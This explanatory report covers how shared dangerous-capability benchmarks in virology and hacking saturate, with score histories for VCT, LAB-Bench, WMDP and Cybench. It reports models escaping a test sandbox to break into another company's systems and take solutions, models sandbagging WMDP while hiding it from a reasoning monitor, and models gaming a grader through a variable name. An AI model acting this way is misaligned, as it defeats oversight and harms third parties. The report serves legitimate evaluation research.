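# Keeping Shared Dangerous Capability Benchmarks Useful: Saturation, Renewal, Versioning and Funding

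## What shared hazard tests are for and why they need upkeep

A dangerous capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises, called items or tasks, that measures a skill that could contribute to serious harm. Testers give each AI model the same items, score the answers by the same rule, and report a number, usually the share of items the model got right. Most of the skills are ones that virologists and security engineers use at work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. For example, a model weakens such a constraint if it can stand in for a trained specialist whom an attack has so far needed.

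AI developers use benchmark scores to help decide what protections a model needs before release. By 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, policies that set out how a company will identify, measure and contain catastrophic risks. The European Union's Code of Practice calls on its signatories to supply one to the EU AI Office, and California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish theirs (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A framework typically names a threshold, such as "could significantly help a non-expert carry out a sophisticated cyberattack", and benchmark scores are part of the evidence on whether a model has reached it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft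 and OpenAI, advises firms to combine several tests because a single result is rarely conclusive.

A shared benchmark, one that several organisations run, also lets an outsider compare one company's model with another's, and this year's models with last year's.

### Who runs the tests and where results appear

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, states that the company ran most of its evaluations in-house and that outside evaluators also tested various iterations of the model. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safety measures at release, and most published scores appear there. Other organizations often supply the test items. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the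 nonprofit's tracking of AI companies, lists SecureBio, FutureHouse and Faculty.ai among the suppliers.

Public institutes run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked hacking ability since 2023 with progressively harder tests, and it publishes findings on named models, as in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026 the testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions and the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy argued that governments need their own unseen tests because models overfit to widely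 circulated ones.

Some government testing is not public. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of American models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September.

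Independent evaluators work for both developers and governments. One of them, Irregular, released a new hacking benchmark in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### The three formats

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of multiple-choice questions with images about practical problems in virology. An invented baking question in the same format might read: "These loaves rise fully in the tin, then sink soon after they go into the oven. Which change is most likely to help? (a) More flour on the worktop. (b) A shorter final rise. (c) A darker tin. (d) Colder butter." The answer is (b). An experienced bread baker sees this quickly, while someone who has only read recipes may not, and questions of this kind are meant to test that practical knowledge. A program can mark the answers by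 comparing letters, so the test is easy to run on every new model.

To create a lab-protocol question, the question writer takes a written protocol that works, alters or removes a step, describes the disappointing result, and asks what to correct. In the bread case, the model would get the whole recipe with the final rise changed from one hour to four, and have to find the fault. Some versions are multiple choice, while others ask for free text, which a grader compares with a reference answer.

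In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden string of text, the flag. The name comes from hacking competitions in which teams do the same. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 such tasks from four competitions. Each includes a description of the goal, a set of starter files, and a program that checks the answer. Suppose the goal is to find the secret string on a library's practice website. The files contain the site's source code, where a programmer has carelessly left the address of an unlisted page. The model types commands, reads the output and tries again until it opens the page, which displays "blue-teapot-42". It scores 1 if it submits that string and 0 otherwise. *Cybench* also splits tasks into smaller steps for partial credit, since most full tasks were beyond the models it tested in 2024.

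CTF tasks are closer to real work than a quiz is, but they are still artificial. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their instructions give the model a clear objective, whereas a real intruder works under ambiguity. A cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a full multi-step attack, is less artificial but may have no defenders.

### Reading a score

A raw percentage means little without a *human baseline*, the score or completion time of human experts on the same items. For the VCT, Anthropic gives an expert average of 22.1%. Cybench uses the time the first human team took to solve each task in the original competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

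A benchmark's *ceiling* is the highest meaningful score it can give, which is below 100% if some items are faulty. If 2 of 40 tasks have broken files or a wrong answer key, the ceiling is 38 out of 40, or 95%. *Headroom* is the difference between the best current score and the ceiling. If the best model solves 36 of the 40 tasks, the headroom is two tasks, or five percentage points. *Saturation* occurs when the strongest models score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

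Models can outscore experts on a benchmark without saturating it, though people often confuse the two. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, notes that models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another. On the VCT, for example, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, well over twice the expert average but far below 100%. The study also distinguishes saturation from stagnation, where the top models' scores cluster far below the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate models again when a new kind of model arrives, but a saturated one has almost no room left for scores to differ.

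A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets at each task. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, often averaged over repeated trials. Other measures allow more attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 20%, that chance rises to 89% with ten attempts and 99.9% with thirty. Both kinds of measure are in use. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, cites one hacking benchmark at thirty attempts and another at one.

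Attempts are one part of *elicitation*, which also includes the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers give a model to draw out its best performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes that competence from the performance observed in a test. Poor elicitation and refusals both leave a gap between the two. Anthropic ran its automated virology tests partly on a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, because refusals were lowering scores, but even that snapshot occasionally refused. There is no standard method of elicitation, which makes it hard to compare results between developers, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges for hacking tests.

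*Contamination* usually pushes scores the other way. It occurs when a benchmark's items or answers are in a model's training data, or when the model can obtain them during the test. Zhang and colleagues chose competition tasks from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the risk that models had trained on them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models obtained solutions to the test there.

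### What a low score and a perfect score can support

If a route to harm requires a certain skill and a benchmark measures that skill well, then a model that fails the benchmark, after a serious effort to draw out its best performance, probably cannot enable harm by that route. Using a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a *rule-out*. The literature on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) calls this reasoning an inability argument. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the underlying premise that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in tests likely cannot cause harm by using it. For some years the argument was easy to make. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls it "safety-through-incompetence" and describes how poor results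 gave developers an implicit case for releasing their models.

Passing a hazard test does not show that a model is dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes the reasoning that a model without the skills to solve hacking challenges is unlikely to help an attacker much, while consistent success on them is probably a minimum requirement for being useful in real operations. A harmless model can also meet that requirement.

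A maximum score doesn't show how far past the test a model can go. If one model can only just solve the hardest of 40 tasks, and another could solve tasks ten times as hard, both score 100%, so testers learn only a lower bound on each model's ability. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 his company had found public hacking benchmarks "totally saturated", and that they measured only the "most bare bones fundamentals".

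The other unknown is what happens outside the test. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a testing framework, treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm, with actual harm also depending on the setting in which the model runs, the user's intent and any filters on its output. Some evidence from biology shows that a gain in writing protocols need not carry over to laboratory work. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But it also reports a trial in which 153 people did physical laboratory work, and the models made no significant difference to how many completed the steps. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do.

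Low scores can mislead too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that the inability argument assumes a model is performing at its best, but a model might underperform deliberately or because it wasn't given the right tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. That seems right if "rule out" means proof, but a low score after thorough elicitation is still some evidence, among several pieces, that a model lacks the capability, while a perfect score provides no such evidence.

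Anthropic's September 2026 card shows what a developer can still conclude when scores are high. Mythos 5.1 beat the expert average on the VCT and passed the company's own 0.80 mark on two long-form virology tasks. Partly on this evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and applied the matching safeguards as a precaution. It classed the result of a test of automated influence campaigns as inconclusive; the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Anthropic did rule out that the model could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, but that judgement drew on expert reviewers and harder tasks. Once models saturate an easy test, a developer can rule out only more demanding skills, and only if someone has built a test for them.

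### Static benchmarks, living benchmarks and standing suites

A *static benchmark* keeps the same items throughout its use. The maintainers of a *living benchmark* add, repair and withdraw items on a schedule. A *standing suite* is a set of benchmarks, static or living, that an organisation keeps in continuous use across developers and years.

Good intentions do not make a benchmark a living one. Zhang and colleagues designed Cybench so that others could add tasks, and intended it "to remain relevant for years to come". By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was solving every task in the 35-task subset that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, a set of online notes on that model's system card. Keeping a suite useful takes work that somebody has to do repeatedly, in roughly this order:

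1. Watch for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of their 60 benchmarks. Theirs were general tests of language models, so the proportion may differ for hazard tests, but the maintainer of any suite needs a routine check of whether the top scores still differ by more than chance.
2. Renew the tasks, by writing harder or newer ones and repairing faulty ones. Secrecy may not be a substitute. Akhtar and colleagues saw no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of theirs were private.
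3. Link the scores. A model's 60% on new items is not comparable with an older model's 60% on old ones until a statistical step puts both on one scale. Maintainers can keep some items unchanged, run some models on both sets, or use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together.
4. Publish versions, each a numbered and frozen state of the items, the scoring rule and the test conditions. Small changes matter here. When Anthropic updated its VCT set-up to support newer models' settings, two earlier models swapped places, with shifts of three and four points that the company does not consider meaningful.
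5. Retire what no longer informs anyone. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test on the screening of DNA orders because it doubts that the scores say much about whether the designs would work in biological reality. A test can thus outlive its usefulness before models reach the maximum.
6. Pay for it. Experts curated DualChem's 600 questions and evaluators at doctoral level reviewed them, and a suite that renews its items needs that kind of labour again and again. The source of the money also affects how far outsiders trust the results, since the developers with the most to spend on tests are the ones whose models the tests judge.

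## How scores on virology and lab-protocol tests approached the maximum

When the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) came out in April 2025, the best models already outscored the experts. The test has 322 questions, and 57 virologists contributed to it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the results, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions. Scores have kept rising since but remain well below 100%. Scores on older, easier biology tests approached the maximum sooner. Much of the recent testing uses questions that outsiders cannot see.

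### The Virology Capabilities Test

The marking rule makes the VCT harder than an ordinary multiple-choice test. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, followed by four to ten statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the rule that SecureBio prefers, under which a model must pick every true statement and no false one to get any credit. If the bread question had six statements, two of them true, a model that picked only one of the two would score zero. Guessing rarely works, since tossing a coin for each statement gives the right set one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

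Under this rule, a model that fails four questions in ten may still be judging most statements correctly. If a test-taker judges each of six statements correctly with probability *q*, independently, the chance of a fully correct answer is *q*^6. At 78% per statement, that chance is about 22%, roughly the expert average. At 92%, it is about 61%, roughly the best score in late 2026. Real statements are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Mistakes in the answer key add up in the same way. If 2% of the key's judgements were wrong, about 11% of six-statement questions would contain an error, and the highest achievable score would be near 89%.

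TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks VCT results, lists OpenAI's o1 at 35%. o1 came out in December 2024, so at least one model had passed the expert average before the test was public. In April 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the VCT. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives the newest score, about 61%.

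| Model | Released or tested | VCT score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 19% | TakeoverBench |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | TakeoverBench |
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | TakeoverBench |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 55.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% | OpenAI |
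| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | SecureBio |

Progress has slowed. The best score rose 25 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, and then 17 points in the next nineteen. Models may be nearing a ceiling set by disputed answers. Ho and Berg, whose review is discussed below, note that the questions are so specialised that they reach the limits of what experts agree on. Alternatively, developers may have put less virology into training. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) provides slight evidence for this. The model, which OpenAI trained further for the life sciences but not specifically on virology, matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biological hazard test except this one.

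Differences of two or three points in the table mean little, because the testers treat refusals differently. OpenAI reports a raw score and an upper bound that counts each refusal as a correct answer, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a raw score of 55.8% and an upper bound of 63.1%, which implies that the model refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those out would give about 60%, compared with 57.8% in SecureBio's own run of the same model. The set of questions may also have changed, since OpenAI described 350 questions in July 2026 and 322 in September.

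Anthropic called the VCT saturated in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4 because the model had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg (2025), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought this was probably a mistake. The best score was then 43.8%, and they found it implausible that half the questions were impossible to get right, given how carefully SecureBio had reviewed them. Later scores support their view, since the test continued to distinguish between models for another year and a half.

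Developers also still use the VCT, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) includes it among its tests. SecureBio now also runs a revised version, VCT-v2, which it designed to resist shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the revision, so the shortcuts that SecureBio removed can't explain much of the original score. However, OpenAI can no longer use the VCT to rule out that a model has reached its lower threshold for biology. It set its warning mark at 31%, near the 80th percentile of 36 experts, and every recent flagship model scores far above that.

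### Tests that ran out sooner

Ho and Berg published their review on 13 June 2025. They read the latest model cards of eight developers, sorted the biology evaluations by type, and charted scores on the publicly described tests over time, alongside human baselines from earlier papers. They found no published biology results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. At the developers that did report results, automatically marked question sets were the most common kind of evaluation, making up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

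Three public tests came up most often. One was the VCT. Another was LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, whose multiple-choice sections include ProtocolQA, on faulty laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios, on planning work with DNA. The last was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 1,273 biology questions. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated and made an exception of the VCT. On most of the tests they charted, models had moved from below the experts in early 2023 to clearly above them. (Their opening summary goes further and describes all the public tests as saturated, which their own figure for the VCT contradicts.)

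| Test | Released | Expert baseline, and when models passed it | Called saturated | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | April 2025 | 22.1% average; passed by December 2024 | May 2025, by Anthropic; Ho and Berg disagreed | Still reported |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | July 2024 | Probably passed by June 2025 | June 2025, by Ho and Berg | OpenAI uses a free-text form |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | By April 2025 | 54% (80th percentile); not passed by GPT-6 Astra | No | Still reported by OpenAI |
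| Cloning Scenarios | July 2024 | Probably passed by June 2025 | June 2025, by Ho and Berg | Not in OpenAI's or SecureBio's biology suites |
| WMDP, biology part | March 2024 | Probably passed by June 2025 | June 2025, by Ho and Berg | OpenAI uses WMDP to study deliberate underperformance |
| BioLP-bench | August 2024 | – | – | Not in OpenAI's or SecureBio's biology suites |

It isn't surprising that scores on LAB-Bench and WMDP approached the maximum first. WMDP was built for research on making models forget hazardous knowledge, and Ho and Berg think many of its questions read like a science quiz. For ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, the question writers planted artificial errors in published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these resemble the errors people make, and point out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. BioLP-bench also asks models to find planted errors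 in protocols, but it never became one of the three most widely reported tests.

Models had largely mastered ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI made 108 of them hard again with little effort by removing the options and asking for short written answers. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took this version, and their 80th-percentile score was 54%. OpenAI reported 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra in September, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Not all of the remaining gap is room for models to improve.

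Even strong experts miss nearly half the questions, which may mean that the marking rejects some reasonable answers. The newer model did no better than the older one.

WMDP can also be used to test whether models can hide deliberate underperformance. A saturated test suits this purpose because the testers already know what the model can do. In September 2026 OpenAI told its models to underperform on 400 WMDP questions, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then told them to hide this from a monitor that reads their written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all the deliberately wrong answers from GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those from GPT-6 Astra. This makes it harder to rule out a dangerous capability from a low score on any other test, because a capable model could underperform without the monitor detecting it.

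### What has changed since the review

Private tests have also started to become less useful. OpenAI has an unpublished test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, which it built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Another of its tests, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions based on 52 protocols that scientists wrote down from their own lab work. In July 2026 OpenAI said that both tests might be saturated, because its new models scored below GPT-5.5 on each. The best of the new models scored 84.1% on the multiple-choice test, counting refusals as correct, and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench.

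The first of these judgements is easier to accept than the second. A score of 48% leaves a lot of room for improvement unless the ceiling is very low, and with 156 questions, chance alone can move a score by about four points. Scores on TroubleshootingBench seem to have stagnated rather than reached the maximum. OpenAI repeated in September that it was considering retiring both tests, but its 30 October addendum still listed both.

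Refusals also make GPT-6 Astra's scores harder to interpret. The model's raw score on the Gryphon questions was 63.3%, below the expert mark of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised it to 90%, a difference of 16 out of 60 questions. OpenAI attributes such increases mostly to safety training, so a trend in the adjusted scores would partly reflect how often models refuse to answer.

A benchmark that looks saturated overall can still contain useful tasks. In an August 2026 RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks now provide little information, but a harder set still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter more for real-world risk. This refines Ho and Berg's verdict, which was about whole benchmarks.

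Their list of silent developers is also out of date. xAI now describes testing biological capability before release, with outside work by the evaluator LatchBio. *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe's (2026) account of SecureBio's year, reports that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's evaluations.

### The tests that took over

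SecureBio has built three private question sets. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test follows the VCT's model but focuses on work that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology has 96 free-text questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Graders mark the answers against lists of points that must or must not appear.

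Models were already ahead of people when these tests were introduced. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts that model above every human expert on all of them, with about 60% on the molecular biology test and 68% on World-Class Biology. These scores are well below the nominal maximum, but later models have made little progress toward it. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on World-Class Biology, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol in the same comparison, and 65.9% on the pathogen test, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra then improved slightly on the pathogen test but scored lower on the other two.

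SecureBio also sets tasks that an AI agent carries out with software. In one, ReproBAIT, the agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it, and the score is the copy's performance as a percentage of the original's. SecureBio reports scores of 77.9% to 106.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the task. Scores can exceed 100% because a copy can outperform the original, which makes this kind of scoring attractive for a test that has to last.

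OpenAI designed its newer tests for its higher threshold, Critical, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. For GPT-6 Astra, it kept one older test and added three in which the model predicts results from unpublished experiments. The model scored below the warning mark on all four. On one of the new tests, about how small changes affect a well-studied human protein, it scored 0.40, and the mark was 0.60. OpenAI calls these marks preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

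It retired two other tests because of flaws unrelated to saturation. Models scored low on both, but the flaws meant that those scores were no basis for reassurance. In one test, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins really bind, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model worked out that only one did from a variable whose name included "single_true". In the other, the "correct" answers were a second AI model's predictions, so a rising score might have meant only that the tested model was reproducing the second model's mistakes.

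In November 2026 OpenAI added exploratory evaluations for GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes. In Bio-Probe, the model is given a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI checks the estimates against 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which the model does not see. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction problems in computational biology, which are scored separately for accuracy and novelty. A third evaluation, from Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, with no human steering once the run starts. OpenAI has not yet set a level of concern for this evaluation. Two experts in pandemic science also probed a version of the model without safeguards, and judged it weak at coming up with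 new threats.

### Comparing one developer with another

Scores on SecureBio's tests can be compared across developers to some extent, because SecureBio runs the tests on models from several companies and, according to Mueller and Donoughe, licenses evaluations to several laboratories. But the scores leave out refused questions, which makes comparisons less reliable when refusal rates differ widely. Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the molecular biology test and over 90% of the pathogen test, and SecureBio found that it outscored GPT-5.5 on what remained. The questions a model answers may well be easier than the ones it refuses.

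Scores also differ between reports. SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World-Class Biology in April 2026, while OpenAI cited 59.7% for GPT-5.5 in July. On ReproBAIT, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% in SecureBio's summer report but 69% in the September comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which used six tasks. Astra scored 83% in that comparison, 14 points above Sol, but setting its score against Sol's earlier 82% would show almost no gain.

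OpenAI's own evaluations are much harder to compare because they rest on private data and the published results are for OpenAI's models. OpenAI has also changed its warning marks. Between its cards of 3 June and 9 July 2026, the mark fell from 50% to 30% for the protein-binding test and rose from 80% to 90% for a DNA design test.

Sharing a test does not make results comparable if companies report them differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against STREAM, a set of reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, and found that developers report on the same benchmark in different ways, for example on the VCT. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA. No evaluation in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19. Ho and Berg had complained in 2025 that, outside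 the saturated public tests, people rarely learn how one company's model does on another's test. The tests that replaced the saturated ones have mostly made this worse, with SecureBio's the main exception.

### Written answers and laboratory work

Many biologists would object that these scores are weak evidence of what happens at a laboratory bench, because someone can know exactly why a culture failed and still lack the manual skill to grow one. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), a review by a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, is largely about the gap between what the evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk. Ho and Berg add that weapons work needs equipment and premises, which question sets barely cover. OpenAI conceded a related point in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which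 introduced BioBasicsBench. The benchmark's 100 tasks use raw experimental data because benchmarks built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

The best evidence for the objection is the 153-person laboratory trial, in which models made no significant difference. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, discuss it alongside a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, where novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. By mid-2025 the best models scored about twice the expert average on the VCT, so passing that baseline was evidently not enough to turn novices into competent laboratory workers. The models may have helped a little, since the trial found modest gains in intermediate steps. The models of late 2026 score about 17 points higher on the VCT than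 those of mid-2025.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for manual skill limits misuse. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis arguing that people overstate this barrier. Ho and Berg take a middle position. They write that expert virologists do not seem to rank physical know-how far above the other obstacles, and that some practical knowledge can be put into words, which is the part the VCT measures. Mueller and Donoughe, who sell such tests, call the link between scores and real-world risk an open question.

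Developers can no longer use the VCT to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, whatever high scores prove about danger. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, although they did not think the evaluations gave strong evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon. OpenAI reasons similarly. GPT-6 Astra scored above the marks on three of OpenAI's four lower-threshold tests, so OpenAI treats it as High capability in biology as a precaution and says that further laboratory studies could change this classification.

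## How scores on hacking tests approached the maximum

The best scores on hacking tests have approached the maximum, while those on the biology tests still in use have levelled off some way below 100%. In August 2024 the best model solved fewer than a fifth of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. By April 2026 one model was solving every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it. Marking is one likely reason for the difference. Disputed answers may be holding down the virology scores, whereas capture-the-flag tasks are marked on whether the model recovers the flag.

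### Cybench in 2024

Zhang and colleagues took tasks in six categories, including cryptography and web security, from competitions for professional-level hackers. Many competition tasks are too complex to rebuild afterwards, so the team wrote a solution script for every task they used to confirm that it still worked and could be solved. A score of 100% was therefore possible in principle.

Zhang and colleagues measured a task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it had taken, rather than by the points competition organisers usually assign before anyone has tried it. These times predicted well which tasks the models would fail. Without hints, none of the eight models solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, and the hardest task had taken about 25 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. With three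 attempts, and either web search or a more realistic command line, it solved 20%.

Those scores came from tests that allowed very few tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each model got 15 rounds per task, with at most 6,000 tokens of input and usually 2,000 of output per round, or about 120,000 tokens per task. By 2026 testers were allowing tens of millions of tokens for a hard task, so some of the later rise in scores came from the larger allowance.

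Some of the rise in scores may also have come from memorised solutions. Nearly half the tasks were newer than the training data of all but one of the models tested in 2024, but a model trained in 2025 or 2026 could have seen any of them. The team published its code and data, and the competition organisers had already published detailed solutions. Zhang and colleagues cite a cautionary result from another set of hacking tasks, on which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in a 2022 final but scored nothing on the 2023 final, which took place after its training data ended.

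### Anthropic's scores and how they changed

Anthropic ran most of Cybench on each new model but left out a growing number of tasks, citing infrastructure and, in the earlier cards, time. It reported results on 39 tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, 37 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 35 for Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview card also gives revised scores for three older models in a chart, which is transcribed in online notes on the card. All scores below are pass@1.

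| Model | 39 tasks, November 2025 | 37 tasks, February 2026 | 35 tasks, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 1.00 |

Opus 4.5 thus has three different scores on what looks like one benchmark. Dropping tasks can't fully explain the jump from 0.79 to 0.89. If the 35 tasks were all among the earlier 37, and Opus 4.5 had failed both dropped tasks every time, its score would have risen only to about 0.84. Anthropic's explanation for the rest is that it had caught grading errors that marked successful submissions as wrong.

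These errors matter for dating Cybench's saturation. Anthropic had already called the test saturated in February, when Opus 4.6 scored 0.93, which might have seemed to leave seven points of headroom. After the corrections the same model scored 1.00, so most of the apparent headroom came from faulty marking, and Anthropic was right. Wrongly rejecting a few correct answers is easy to overlook while models fail most of the tasks, but it starts to matter as scores approach the maximum.

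In April, Mythos Preview solved each of 35 Cybench tasks in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". The model had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, so the company was also considering whether to keep reporting those results.

Anthropic's wider suite, which combined Cybench with custom tasks, had the same problem two months earlier. Opus 4.6 solved 45 of 49 tasks at least once in thirty attempts. Anthropic then tested Sonnet 4.6, which it did not consider a frontier model, and got the same count in each of the five categories it reported. Allowing thirty attempts can hide a real difference between models. On Cybench, both models scored 100% by that measure, but Opus 4.6 was three points ahead on pass@1.

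### What a subset does to comparisons

A perfect score on 35 of the 40 tasks is compatible with anything from 87.5% to 100% on the full set. If another developer reported 92% on all 40, nobody could tell from the two figures which model was better. The range is just as wide for lower scores, so Opus 4.5's 0.89 on 35 tasks could mean anything from 78% to 90% on the full set.

The missing tasks may also be unusual. Anthropic dropped them because they were awkward to run, and a task that needs several servers may be harder than average, or just more fragile. A fair comparison would rescore both models on the tasks that both attempted, which requires each developer to publish results task by task. The subset matters less for deciding whether Cybench is still worth running, because five tasks that a developer cannot run give it no room to measure further improvement.

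Newer private tests can be even harder to compare. Several developers report scores on CyScenarioBench, a test from the evaluator Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, each lab's scores on this benchmark come from tasks unique to that lab. Irregular's two figures are a reasonable measure of OpenAI's progress, but comparing them with Anthropic's scores would mean comparing results from different tests.

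### Expert-level tasks and CyberGym

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its own capture-the-flag tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The upper levels can still distinguish between models that have mastered the lower ones. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

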